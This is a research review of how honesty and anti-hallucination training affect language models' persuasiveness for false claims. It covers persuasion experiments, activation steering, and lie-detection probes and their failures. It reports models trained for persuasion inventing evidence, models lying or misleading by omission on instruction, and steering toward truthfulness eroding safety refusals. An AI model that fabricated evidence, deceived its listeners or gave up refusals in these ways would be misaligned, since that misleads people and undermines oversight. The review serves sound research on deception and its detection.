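A truth advantage has three possible causes. True claims usually have better evidence, listeners may already know the answer, and the arguer may be less able or less willing to defend what it takes to be false. As a rough approximation, the gap G between a persuader's success with true and false claims is

G = C + L + A

where C is the contribution of the claim, L that of the listener and A that of the arguer. Spillover would increase A. The causes don't simply add up in practice. As the bare hints suggest, a listener's knowledge may have little effect until there is an argument to criticise.

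The formula helps to explain what a human comparison can and can't show. In the quiz study, Claude and the human persuaders faced the same questions and similar listeners, so C and L should roughly cancel out:

A for Claude − A for humans ≈ 42.9 − 49.8 ≈ −7

After removing the other causes, if people argue equally well for truths and falsehoods, Claude does 7 points better when it argues for falsehoods. If people do 10 points worse when they argue for falsehoods, Claude does 3 points worse. The quiz data fit either possibility, but the results from Jones and colleagues make the second more plausible.

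Researchers have better evidence about the claim and the listener. Khan and colleagues kept the same debaters and judge but changed how much the judge could rely on evidence. The judge was much more accurate when the debaters could present only quotations from the story. Accuracy fell when they could present only their own arguments, without the quotation tool, because the wrong side could lie more easily. So the advantage of being right depended on how well the judge could check the evidence, and it changed without any change in the models' training. The best evidence about the listener is that people who were confident and right resisted the models in the quiz experiments, although the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to know the answer.

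The arguer's contribution is the hardest to measure. Jones and colleagues warn that in their experiments the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked neutrally, so the model might argue better for it because it is true or because it is the model's default answer. Human advisers allow a partial check, since they often start out wrong. They argued for the truth about as successfully when they had originally got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%), so for people the truth seemed to help even when they had not initially believed it. Researchers could run the same check on a model by using questions it consistently gets wrong.

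Even if that check showed that a model argues less well against its beliefs, honesty training might not be the cause. The model could have learned this weakness in pre-training, from the writing of people who argue poorly for what they don't believe.

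## Training experiments in which one quality changes another

No published study appears to have trained a model to be honest or accurate and then measured how much its arguments for false claims persuade people. Existing training experiments provide indirect evidence. In some, researchers trained models to persuade and checked whether they became less accurate. In others, researchers trained models to hallucinate less and checked whether the models' writing got worse.

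### Prosecutors trained to win

The experiment closest to a direct test combined a reward for persuasion with penalties for dishonest tactics. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor argued for conviction over three rounds, and another Qwen model, acting as the juror, estimated the probability of guilt after each round. The reward was essentially the rise in that probability. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could count the evidence that the prosecutor had invented.

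The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. A similar instruction made GPT-4o more accurate in the conspiracy experiments, but here it didn't stop the prosecutor from inventing claims when trained with this reward. The smaller of the two main models moved a stubborn juror from 10% to an average of 59% before training and 96% after it. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub, although every case in the collection dates from 1913 or earlier.

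Wei and colleagues then listed 11 forbidden tactics, such as inventing evidence, distorting it and telling the juror what to believe. They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one the prosecutor used:

R = (final belief − initial belief) + 0.1F − 0.3K

F rewards correct formatting, and K is the number of different forbidden tactics in the trial. Inventing evidence therefore increased the reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. But K counts each tactic once, so inventing a second witness added no further penalty.

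After this training, the models used about 56% fewer forbidden tactics and moved the juror about 27% further than before. Training on persuasion alone had increased the movement by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, though from a different starting prompt. So the penalty seems to have removed much of the gain from persuasion training, but the models were still more persuasive than at the start. When the researchers first trained the larger model on honest arguments written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, its gain under the penalty rose to 48.5%. The gain may therefore have been smaller without this step partly because the model hadn't learned good honest arguments.

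Using less invented evidence may explain little of that loss, because the training mostly reduced coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what probability to assign. It was less effective at reducing false and distorted evidence.

Another version of the experiment came closer to honesty training. Partway through a trial, the judge asked the prosecutor whether a particular statement about the case was true, and the prosecutor had to answer truthfully for the court record. Wei and colleagues trained the models to answer these questions correctly while still rewarding them for persuasion. The models became almost perfect at recognising invented evidence, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as models trained on persuasion alone.

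This resembles the training that taught GPT-4.1 to admit its errors when asked, which also had no significant effect on its success at achieving secret aims. In both cases, models learned to answer a direct question honestly but behaved as before in the rest of the conversation. This fits the view that the two qualities are separable. But the prosecutors had a strong incentive to keep inventing evidence, and without that incentive they might have become more honest in their arguments too.

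Unlike the Moon essay, the trials didn't necessarily involve arguing for a false conclusion, since many of the defendants were presumably guilty. Another difference is that the listener was a model. In their published juror prompt, Wei and colleagues tell it that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true. Invented evidence should work unusually well on a juror with that instruction, so the results may exaggerate how much less persuasive a speaker becomes without it.

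### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

The largest experiments with human listeners also started from persuasion rather than accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and used 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after talking to a model, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the persuading models' claims from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate.

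To make two Llama models more persuasive, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the Llama model in use wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor chose one. This increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues class this method as post-training, but it doesn't change the persuader's weights, and neither does choosing among drafts in the debate experiments. The unchanged weights may explain why accuracy fell so little here, while the Old Bailey prosecutors, whose weights did change, invented six times as much as before.

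A different method raised accuracy without an apparent loss of persuasion. The researchers fine-tuned the same Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points, and persuasion rose by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, so a sizeable loss is unlikely. However, the fine-tuning trained the models to persuade rather than to be accurate, which could have offset some harm to persuasion from greater accuracy.

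Prompts and model versions followed the more familiar pattern, in which greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, moving opinion by 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to persuade. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The March 2025 version was also 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference probably comes from post-training, but outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed.

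The common factor in these cases is the number of claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions.

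Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive, after accounting for the total number of claims. When they told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which could be due to chance. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 points, so this was a weak test of how fabrication affects persuasion.

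### Why the trade-off may not run in reverse

Even if training for persuasion makes a model less accurate, training for accuracy doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive. A reward for persuasion doesn't measure accuracy, so if longer lists of claims are more persuasive, the model will learn to add claims beyond those it can state reliably, and its accuracy will fall as a side effect. A reward for accuracy changes the model differently, and the effect on persuasion depends on how the model raises its accuracy score.

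A simple formula shows the difference. Suppose that persuasion P depends on the total number of claims, n, and the number of inaccurate ones, m:

P = a + b·n + d·m

Here a is the persuasion that doesn't depend on claims, b is the persuasion that any claim adds, and d is the extra persuasion that an inaccurate claim adds. The political experiments suggest that b is about 0.30 and give no evidence that d is above zero.

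If a model makes 25 claims and 62% are accurate, about 9.5 are inaccurate. The formula predicts a loss of 9.5 × 0.30 ≈ 2.9 points if accuracy training teaches the model to omit the inaccurate claims, and no loss if it teaches the model to replace them with accurate ones, because n stays the same. This calculation treats a correlation across prompts as if each claim caused a fixed amount of persuasion, so the numbers are only illustrative.

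The formula suggests that accuracy training could make a model less persuasive if it leads the model to say less. Some methods for reducing hallucination do reward saying less. Replacing false claims with true ones is also harder when arguing for a conspiracy theory, because fewer true claims support it than support a political position.

Training a model for users' approval can also make it less likely to report the truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The researchers measured how closely the model's claims matched the information it had seen, using Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Cramér's V fell from 0.575 before training to 0.269 after. Multiple-choice questions suggested that the model could still largely identify the truth, even though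 it had become less likely to report it.

The Old Bailey prosecutors became worse at telling invented evidence from real evidence as persuasion training went on, especially when questioned mid-trial. Some of their inventions may therefore have been hallucinations rather than lies. Training that restored their ability to tell the difference would not necessarily stop them from lying, as the experiment with the judge's questions showed.

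*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured human readers' responses after successive stages of training. The researchers started with a small Llama model whose safeguards had already been weakened, then trained it on conspiracy web pages and, after that, on persuasive arguments. The 835 participants, all US residents, read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation.

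Texts from the conspiracy-trained model raised average agreement by 0.103 on the study's scale, compared with 0.056 for neutral texts. When the model had also been trained on persuasive arguments, its texts raised agreement by 0.178. So adding this training made the model more persuasive than training on conspiracy material alone. The study didn't test the model before its conspiracy training, so we can't tell whether training on unreliable text made it more or less persuasive.

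GPT-4 did no better than the neutral texts, with a rise of 0.055. It differed from the Llama model in far more than honesty, so OpenAI's honesty training may not explain the result. The result also fits poorly with the political conversations in the UK, where OpenAI's later models were among the strongest persuaders. Neither study included a version of a model with extra honesty training.

### Training against hallucination and the quality of writing

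Research on writing comes at the problem from the accuracy side. In *HARPO* (2026), Yu, Jiang and colleagues at Huawei tried to reduce hallucination in small Qwen models without making their writing dull. Here a hallucination is text that the source material given to the model doesn't support. A second model marks any unsupported passages, and the reward is

R = 1 + W, if there are no unsupported passages

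R = −(unsupported text ÷ total text), if there are any

W is a score for writing quality that counts only when the second model detects no hallucination in the response. A brilliant summary with 5% unsupported text receives −0.05, while a plain but faithful one receives the basic reward of 1 plus W. The researchers also began training with mostly creative tasks and gradually shifted to tasks that required faithfulness to a source.

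The table compares five versions of one model, Qwen3-4B. Higher writing and general scores are better.

| Training | Summaries with hallucinations | Creative writing | Difficult general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 7.34% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Reward for avoiding hallucination only | 0.72% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Reward for writing only | 24.31% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.73% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
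| HARPO | 1.08% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training only against hallucination cut the creative-writing score by 43%. A model trained only to write well hallucinated more than three times as often as before, so the trade-off ran in both directions here, unlike in the political conversations. HARPO reduced hallucination almost as much as training only against it did, and still improved the writing. The writing got worse when training rewarded faithfulness alone, and a developer could avoid this by also rewarding good writing.

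The damage also extended beyond creative work. The score on difficult general prompts fell by 53%, and the model's responses became shorter and more cautious. If this habit carried over to persuasion, the model would make fewer claims on either side of a question, making it a weaker advocate for true claims as well as false ones. Asking for longer answers might easily reverse the loss, but the researchers didn't test this.

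The reduction in hallucination is less certain than the table suggests. The same model supplied the rewards and measured the hallucinations, so the trained models may have learned to score well with that particular model. Yu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once and tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

For arguing a false case, the definition of hallucination matters more than the numbers, because the judge checks whether a response matches its source, not whether it is true. If a user supplied Moon-hoax articles and asked for a persuasive summary, a faithful essay would pass and be rewarded for its writing. An essay that cited an invented memo would fail unless one of the articles mentioned the memo. This kind of training could therefore produce a very capable advocate for a falsehood, as long as somebody else provided the false material.

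In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied three methods that reduce hallucination without retraining to Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, then measured the models' creativity in programming and storytelling. They expected all three methods to make the models less creative, but the effects on divergent thinking, the ability to produce varied and original ideas, went in opposite directions.

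In Chain of Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft, answers them and then revises. This method increased the variety of wording in storytelling by about 2% to 8%. In programming, it led the smallest Llama model to use up to 12.5% more techniques that human solvers hadn't tried. The researchers suggest that questioning a draft stops the model from settling on its first idea.

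Decoding by Contrasting Layers compares a model's next-word predictions from a late layer with those from an earlier layer, and favours words that became more likely between the two. It reduced divergent thinking slightly in most models, and by about 8% in the worst case. Retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model relevant documents before it answers, made little difference in programming, the only task where the researchers used it. None of the methods had much effect on the models' ability to meet a task's requirements.

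These measure variety, and a varied essay isn't necessarily convincing. Still, the mechanisms of the methods labeled "anti-hallucination" suggest that they could affect a one-sided argument such as the Moon essay in very different ways. Chain of Verification might lead the model to check whether the NASA engineer in its memo existed, and then to remove him. It might equally lead the model to check whether the landings were fake, and then to abandon the thesis. Retrieval could supply either rebuttals or hoax literature, depending on the documents it searches. Contrasting layers involves no explicit check on the argument, so it might leave the thesis alone and make the prose a little more predictable.

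### Playing the villain

If honesty and safety training made models scrupulous in every setting, they should struggle to play dishonest characters even in fiction, where nobody is deceived. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Good to be Bad* with 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The characters came mostly from existing stories, and included Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* and the cruel young king Joffrey from *Game of Thrones*. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor, described the character and set the scene.

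A rating model looked for behaviour that didn't fit the character and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the total severity of the lapses, M is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of times the character speaks.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
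| Villains | 2.62 |

The models lost the most points for failing to convey traits such as deceitfulness and manipulativeness, and they often replaced subtle malice with open aggression. However, the overall gap between paragons and villains is only 0.59 points, about the penalty for one additional lapse of the lowest severity.

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but their data can't establish this because they compared released models and had no versions of the same models without the training. Another possible cause is that pre-training provides fewer good examples of villains, who make up only 2.6% of the characters in the larger collection from which the researchers drew. The ratings could also be wrong, since a skilled manipulator often sounds kind and the rating model might score a convincing performance as a failure to be manipulative.

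The number of traits listed for each character does not explain the drop well. Villains have about 11% more traits on average than paragons, which gives a model more ways to slip up. But the largest drop is between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists, and the egoists have slightly fewer traits.

Where the score drops also complicates the explanation based on safety. Rules against harmful content should affect villains much more than egoists, yet the score falls by 0.43 points between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, and by only another 0.09 between egoists and villains. A general habit of being helpful and considerate would fit this pattern better, and that habit could come from many parts of post-training, not just honesty training.

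Even if honesty training does make models worse at playing liars, a model that plays a liar badly could still argue well for a false claim. A model can be unconvincing as a villain because it sounds too reasonable, but sounding reasonable often helps to persuade people. GPT-4o's apparent impartiality may have helped it in this way in the conspiracy experiments.

A more recent comparison shows that a low score can hide a strong ability. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares the results of nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models. In one test, a model wrote short paragraphs of misleading evidence for false answers to factual questions, and another model read each paragraph before answering the question. More capable models tended to score worse on this test but better on most of the others.

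OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs instead of supporting it. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If the corrections never misled the reader, its overall success rate would be about

0.36 × 0.91 ≈ 33%

The 33% alone would make one of the strongest advocates look weak. Across the 15 models, those that declined most often generally had the lowest overall scores but appeared to be the most persuasive when they complied. Claude Fable 5.1 declined 84% of the paragraphs but ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion.

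This comparison supports separability more directly than the villain scores support spillover, because it measures compliance separately from argument strength on claims that are plainly false. It has the usual weaknesses of comparing released models. GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% may also be inflated if the model argued for only the claims that were easiest to defend. The reader it misled was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that may accept things a person would question.

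## What model internals show about lying and honesty

Researchers can sometimes tell whether a model that writes a weak essay for a false claim has lost some skill or is holding back. They examine the numbers inside the model as it writes, or change those numbers to see how its behaviour changes. Most of these experiments involve short lies told by fairly small models with no human audience, so they are better evidence about what makes a model lie than about how well its lies persuade people.

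### Activations, probes and steering

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation, which it updates through a series of layers. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network, made of units called neurons, then processes the result. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 in total.

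A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from activations, such as whether a statement is true. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the model, but the model may not be using it. Steering is a more direct test, because it changes the activations. The researcher adds a fixed vector v to the activation h at chosen layers while the model runs:

h ← h + λv

The number λ sets the strength of the change. If v points toward honesty, a positive λ should make the model more honest and a negative λ less honest.

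*Can LLMs Lie?* used 200 pairs of prompts to find v. One prompt in a pair might ask for a factual description of the capital of France, and the other for a description that deliberately names Berlin. The researchers subtracted the activation under one prompt in each pair from the activation under the other. At each layer, they reduced the 200 differences to one vector using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. They steered the model at layers 10 to 15, where all 200 pairs differed in the same direction along v.

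This procedure finds whatever best separates the two kinds of prompt. That could be honesty, but it could also be the instruction to lie, which appears in only one prompt of each pair.

### Switching off instructed lies

*Can LLMs Lie?* first looked at how Llama-3.1-8B produces a one-word lie. When told to lie about the capital of Australia, the model briefly favoured the right answer, Canberra, in its later layers as it processed the end of the question. It began to favour wrong cities such as Sydney and Perth while processing the few formatting markers that come before every reply, and its final answer was Melbourne.

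The researchers then set parts of the network to zero at those markers. When they zeroed the feed-forward networks in roughly the first half of the layers, the model often told the truth despite the instruction. The same change had much less effect when the model was already trying to answer truthfully. So the model had the right answer available and needed extra processing to replace it with a lie.

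Only a few attention heads were essential to the model's lying when told to. The researchers switched heads off one at a time, each time choosing the head that would reduce lying the most given those already off. They used questions that the model answered wrongly less than 10% of the time when asked plainly, but more than 90% of the time when told to lie. With 12 of the 1,024 heads off, the model's error rate when told to lie fell to about its ordinary hallucination rate when asked plainly.

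The activations also differed between lies and hallucinations. Those for hallucinations were closer to those for true answers, and the differences grew in later layers. This makes sense if hallucinations are failed attempts to answer correctly. It also suggests that training a model not to lie won't necessarily stop it from hallucinating, or vice versa.

These results seem to support separability, since a small change stopped the lying and left the model able to answer questions. But the 12 heads may carry the instruction to lie rather than the skill of lying. In a related test, the researchers stopped the formatting markers from drawing on words such as "lie" and "deceive" in the prompt, which also disrupted the lies. A model that can't register the instruction will answer truthfully, even if it is skilled at lying. A one-word lie, such as naming Melbourne instead of Canberra, also takes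 little skill, because it doesn't require evidence, answers to objections or a sense of what the listener finds convincing.

### Steering toward honesty

Steering allows finer control than switching heads off. When told to lie, Llama-3.1-8B gave honest answers 20% of the time without steering, 60% with λ = 1, and 0% with λ = −1. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 61.3% to 59.7% under the stronger honesty setting. Steering it halfway toward lying lowered the score more, to 57.1%.

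The small loss on MMLU suggests that honesty steering did not badly damage the model's knowledge. But MMLU does not test persuasion, so the model could have become much worse at persuading people without this affecting its score.

*Can LLMs Lie?* also found a direction that separated lies of commission, which state something false, from lies of omission, which leave out something important. When told to lie by omission, the model did so 96% of the time without steering and 13% of the time when steered away from omission. Steering away from omission on this direction also steers toward outright falsehood, so the answers that no longer lied by omission were not necessarily honest. The result suggests that developers could change how a model misleads people without changing whether it does, so a model that stopped inventing evidence could still mislead them with true statements.

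*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) tested steering on larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B. Its steering vector came from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake at work, such as missing a security flaw, and a user asked about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in whether the closing instruction was to report the mistake or deflect the question. Steering with this vector raised the model's score on the MASK honesty benchmark from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method.

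Herbster and colleagues compared two ways of steering Qwen3.6-27B under the dishonest instruction. Without steering, a judge model gave its answers an average honesty score of 31 out of 100. Adding a fixed vector at every token, including those in the prompt, raised the score to 80, while adding it only to the tokens the model was generating raised it to 45. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction before the model starts to answer. If so, much of the gain came from making the model less likely to follow an instruction to deceive. That is a change in compliance, as separability predicts, and it doesn't show that the model became worse at deceiving.

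### A simulated salesperson

The sales experiment in *Can LLMs Lie?* comes closest to measuring how honesty affects persuasion. One model played a salesperson who knew a product's real benefits and drawbacks. Another played a customer who had heard a vague rumour about one of the drawbacks and asked about it over three rounds. A judge model that knew the facts scored the salesperson's honesty from 1 to 10. A second judge saw only the conversation and gave the sales score by rating the product on a 10-point scale.

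The researchers gave the seller 20 different personalities, from one who would do anything to make a sale to one who valued long-term relationships with customers. More honest sellers generally received lower sales scores. Steering sellers toward honesty also tended to lower their scores, while steering the most dishonest sellers further toward lying raised theirs.

But steering gave a better trade-off than changing the personality. At a given level of honesty, the best steered sellers had higher sales scores than the best unsteered ones. One possible reason is that a personality prompt changes more than honesty. A seller told to value long-term relationships might also push less hard for a sale, whereas steering might preserve more of the sales technique. The experiment therefore supports both sides of the argument. Making the seller more honest made it less persuasive, as the spillover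 hypothesis would lead us to expect, but steering reduced persuasiveness less than prompting did for the same gain in honesty.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of steering, because it uses the best results from each approach, and trying several steering strengths on top of the 20 personalities gives steering more chances of an unusually good score. But the paper reports that sellers steered toward honesty generally did better than the original trade-off, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

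The reason honesty reduced sales is also unclear. A seller who warns that a helmet can cause severe allergic reactions gives the customer a good reason not to buy it. This resembles GPT-4o changing sides under the accuracy instruction. A low sales score could therefore reflect sellers arguing against the product rather than making weaker arguments for it. Like the average belief change E, the sales score doesn't separate these two effects.

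In the paper's one full example, the steered seller was more honest and also did better at selling. The unsteered seller assured a customer with sensitive skin that only "a tiny fraction" of users had problems with the helmet. Two answers later, under questioning, it described reactions that could put people in hospital. The steered seller mentioned the risk in its first answer. It scored 7 for honesty and 4 for sales, compared with 4 and 3 for the unsteered seller, which may have lost credibility by contradicting itself. A one-point difference in sales score in a single conversation is weak evidence, but the example illustrates how an unconvincing lie can hurt a seller's performance more than admitting the risk.

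No real customer took part, and the sales judge rated a product it had no use for. Real buyers might not ask the follow-up questions that exposed the unsteered seller, or might distrust a salesperson from the start. Selling a flawed helmet also differs from arguing for a false claim, because a helmet with drawbacks can still be worth buying.

### Steering a player who needs to deceive

Herbster and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance in a text version of the game *Among Us* played entirely by models, in which two impostors try to avoid detection by the rest of the crew. Steering only the impostors toward honesty cut their win rate from 51% to 20% with one method and to 5% with another.

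The 20% figure is the better estimate of how honesty affected the win rate. Both methods changed an activation only when it fell on the dishonest side of a threshold, but the method behind the 5% figure also lowered the model's MMLU score by about 16 points, from 82.2% to 65.8%, while the other lowered it by only about three. The researchers attribute both drops in win rate to honesty because they say neither method measurably harmed the model's abilities, but their MMLU results show that the method behind the 5% figure did.

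An impostor that admits to sabotage loses because it has stopped playing its role, so the win rate again reflects both compliance with the role and skill at it. An honesty vector can also be too crude. The steering suppressed bluffing even though bluffing is part of *Among Us*, just as one-sidedness is part of a requested persuasive essay. Training with well-chosen examples could teach a model to make such exceptions, which would be hard to do with a fixed vector.

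### Playing a conspiracy theorist

Models can keep track of the truth while they argue against it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 short answers from three models, some as an ordinary assistant and others in the role of someone with false beliefs. As an assistant, a model said the 1969 Moon landing was real, but when the prompt called it a "staunch conspiracy theorist", it said the government had filmed the landing on a secret Hollywood set.

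The researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same conspiracy-theorist prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the role. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On Llama-3.3-70B, their new probe averaged 0.976 across 15 roles. The model's activations therefore still differed between what it would say as an assistant and what it said in the role.

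A model can therefore know a claim is false and still assert it, which separability requires. Spillover is still possible, because the same knowledge could lead an honesty-trained model to hedge or concede. The answers were also single sentences, too short to show how well the models would have defended them.

Earlier probes did worse because they mixed honesty with following instructions, a problem that affects much of this research. In one test, von Klinski and colleagues asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate false answers in the right format, such as "[11]", as more truthful than true answers in the wrong format, such as "(13)". One of these probes, built from paired instructions to be honest and untruthful, scored an AUROC of only 0.07. *Can LLMs Lie?* built its steering vectors in much the same way, so they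 may have the same problem.

It is also unclear whether a model that lies on request is trying to deceive anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares such a model to an actor, who says false things without expecting the audience to believe them. If Llama-3.1-8B treated "tell a lie" as a request to play a part, the 12 heads may help it say false things in a role rather than deceive. Switching them off could then make a requested Moon essay worse even though nobody was being misled.

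Training a model against a deception probe could make it worse at fiction and one-sided essays, as well as less deceptive, if developers penalised everything the probe flagged. The baseline probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. This kind of spillover is therefore plausible, though the study did not train a model this way.

### What fine-tuning hides

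Training can change what a model says without erasing the knowledge behind it. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that stopped admitting ignorance after fine-tuning on a specialised task. After fine-tuning on questions that require combining several facts, Llama-3.1-8B more often made up answers to questions that had none.

Probes could still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions using the fine-tuned model's activations. Probes trained on the model before fine-tuning also worked on the fine-tuned model without adjustment. The model's honesty recovered substantially after only 60 small training updates. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model still recognised the limits of its knowledge but had become worse at expressing them.

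They then tried to repair the model without retraining it. They scored each neuron's importance for honest answers, s_hon, and for the specialised task, s_task, and ranked the neurons by

r = s_hon · log(s_hon / s_task)

A neuron ranks highly if it matters a lot for honesty and much less for the specialised task. The researchers returned the top neurons in the most heavily changed layers to their earlier values, then adjusted them to work with the rest of the fine-tuned network. The average F1 score across five tests for identifying unanswerable questions rose from about 52 to 73 out of 100. Accuracy on the specialised task fell only slightly, from 30.65% to 30.30%.

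The repair needed only 256 examples but changed about 20% of the model's parameters, so it was less local than it sounds. When the researchers restored the same number of randomly chosen neurons and made the same adjustment, F1 still rose to 65, a gain of almost two-thirds of the full improvement. So choosing the right neurons helped, but much of the benefit came from partly undoing the fine-tuning.

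Herbster and colleagues also found that honesty-related structure can survive training. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%, but a steering vector from the original model raised the fine-tuned model's score to between 74.6% and 79.4%.

In both studies, training made a model less honest, whereas spillover would come from training that makes a model more honest. If the same pattern holds in that direction, a model that seems to have become bad at arguing for false claims may still have the skill, and a little further training might bring it back. But arguing a case draws on many more abilities than admitting ignorance does, and some of those could change more permanently.

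### Two copies of one model

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) comes closer to directly testing honesty training. Zolfaghari made two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, then trained one copy on correct answers to a set of questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Probes could distinguish the two copies by their activations almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.9997 on the same scale as AUROC.

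Zolfaghari's own checks greatly weaken this evidence that training on falsehoods reorganises a model. Probes could also tell apart two copies trained on random data unrelated to honesty, with scores of about 0.99 to 1, so fine-tuning of almost any kind seems to leave a recognisable trace. The direction linked to wrong answers did not closely match this general trace, so the honesty result may not be entirely due to it. But when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the probes' scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than guessing.

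Steering the models along the same direction didn't settle whether that direction affected their answers, because the effects were small and inconsistent, and stronger steering often made the models repeat words or fragments instead of answering. Zolfaghari also cautions that the experiment can't show whether the copies trained on wrong answers still knew the right ones.

An honesty-trained model and a copy without that training will probably have different activations even if they argue equally well, so a difference in activations isn't enough to show that training changed how well the model argues. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a truth probe that does worse than chance doesn't by itself show that the model no longer represents the truth.

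### When accuracy training weakens refusals

Anti-hallucination training could also make a model more willing to argue for falsehoods. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that hallucination and refusal partly depend on the same attention heads. They trained a small addition to Llama-3-8B on wrong answers to find a direction linked to hallucination, then steered the model the opposite way. The table shows how its behaviour changed. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests in each of two sets that led to an unsafe answer.

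| Steering strength away from hallucination | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The model became more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Refusals also weakened when the researchers altered the 20 attention heads most involved in both behaviours. Two existing methods for making models more truthful had the same side effect.

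An example with invented numbers shows how this could matter for persuasion. Suppose a model writes the Moon essay half the time and refuses otherwise, and its essays move readers by 12 points. The average effect per request is 6 points. If accuracy training raises compliance to 70% but reduces the essays' effect to 10 points, the average rises to 7. The model would then spread the falsehood more effectively overall, even though it is more accurate and its essays are less persuasive.

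This is only a possibility, because most of the harmful requests in these tests weren't requests for false arguments. A truthful answer to a dangerous question can give the user what they want, but a model steered toward truth might respond to a request to argue that the Moon landings were faked by debunking the claim. GPT-5.2 usually avoided promoting conspiracy theories by arguing against them, and making it less likely to refuse wouldn't necessarily change that. Strong steering can also disrupt a model's behavior generally, as in Zolfaghari's experiment, so truthfulness may not be the only cause of the unsafe answers.

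Mahmoud and colleagues also showed that developers can avoid much of the side effect. They identified activation patterns linked to refusal and removed the part of each training update that would have changed them. With this method, the model fine-tuned on common-sense questions gave unsafe answers to 0.58% of AdvBench requests and none of the StrongReject requests. After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, the rates were 9.23% and 9.90%.

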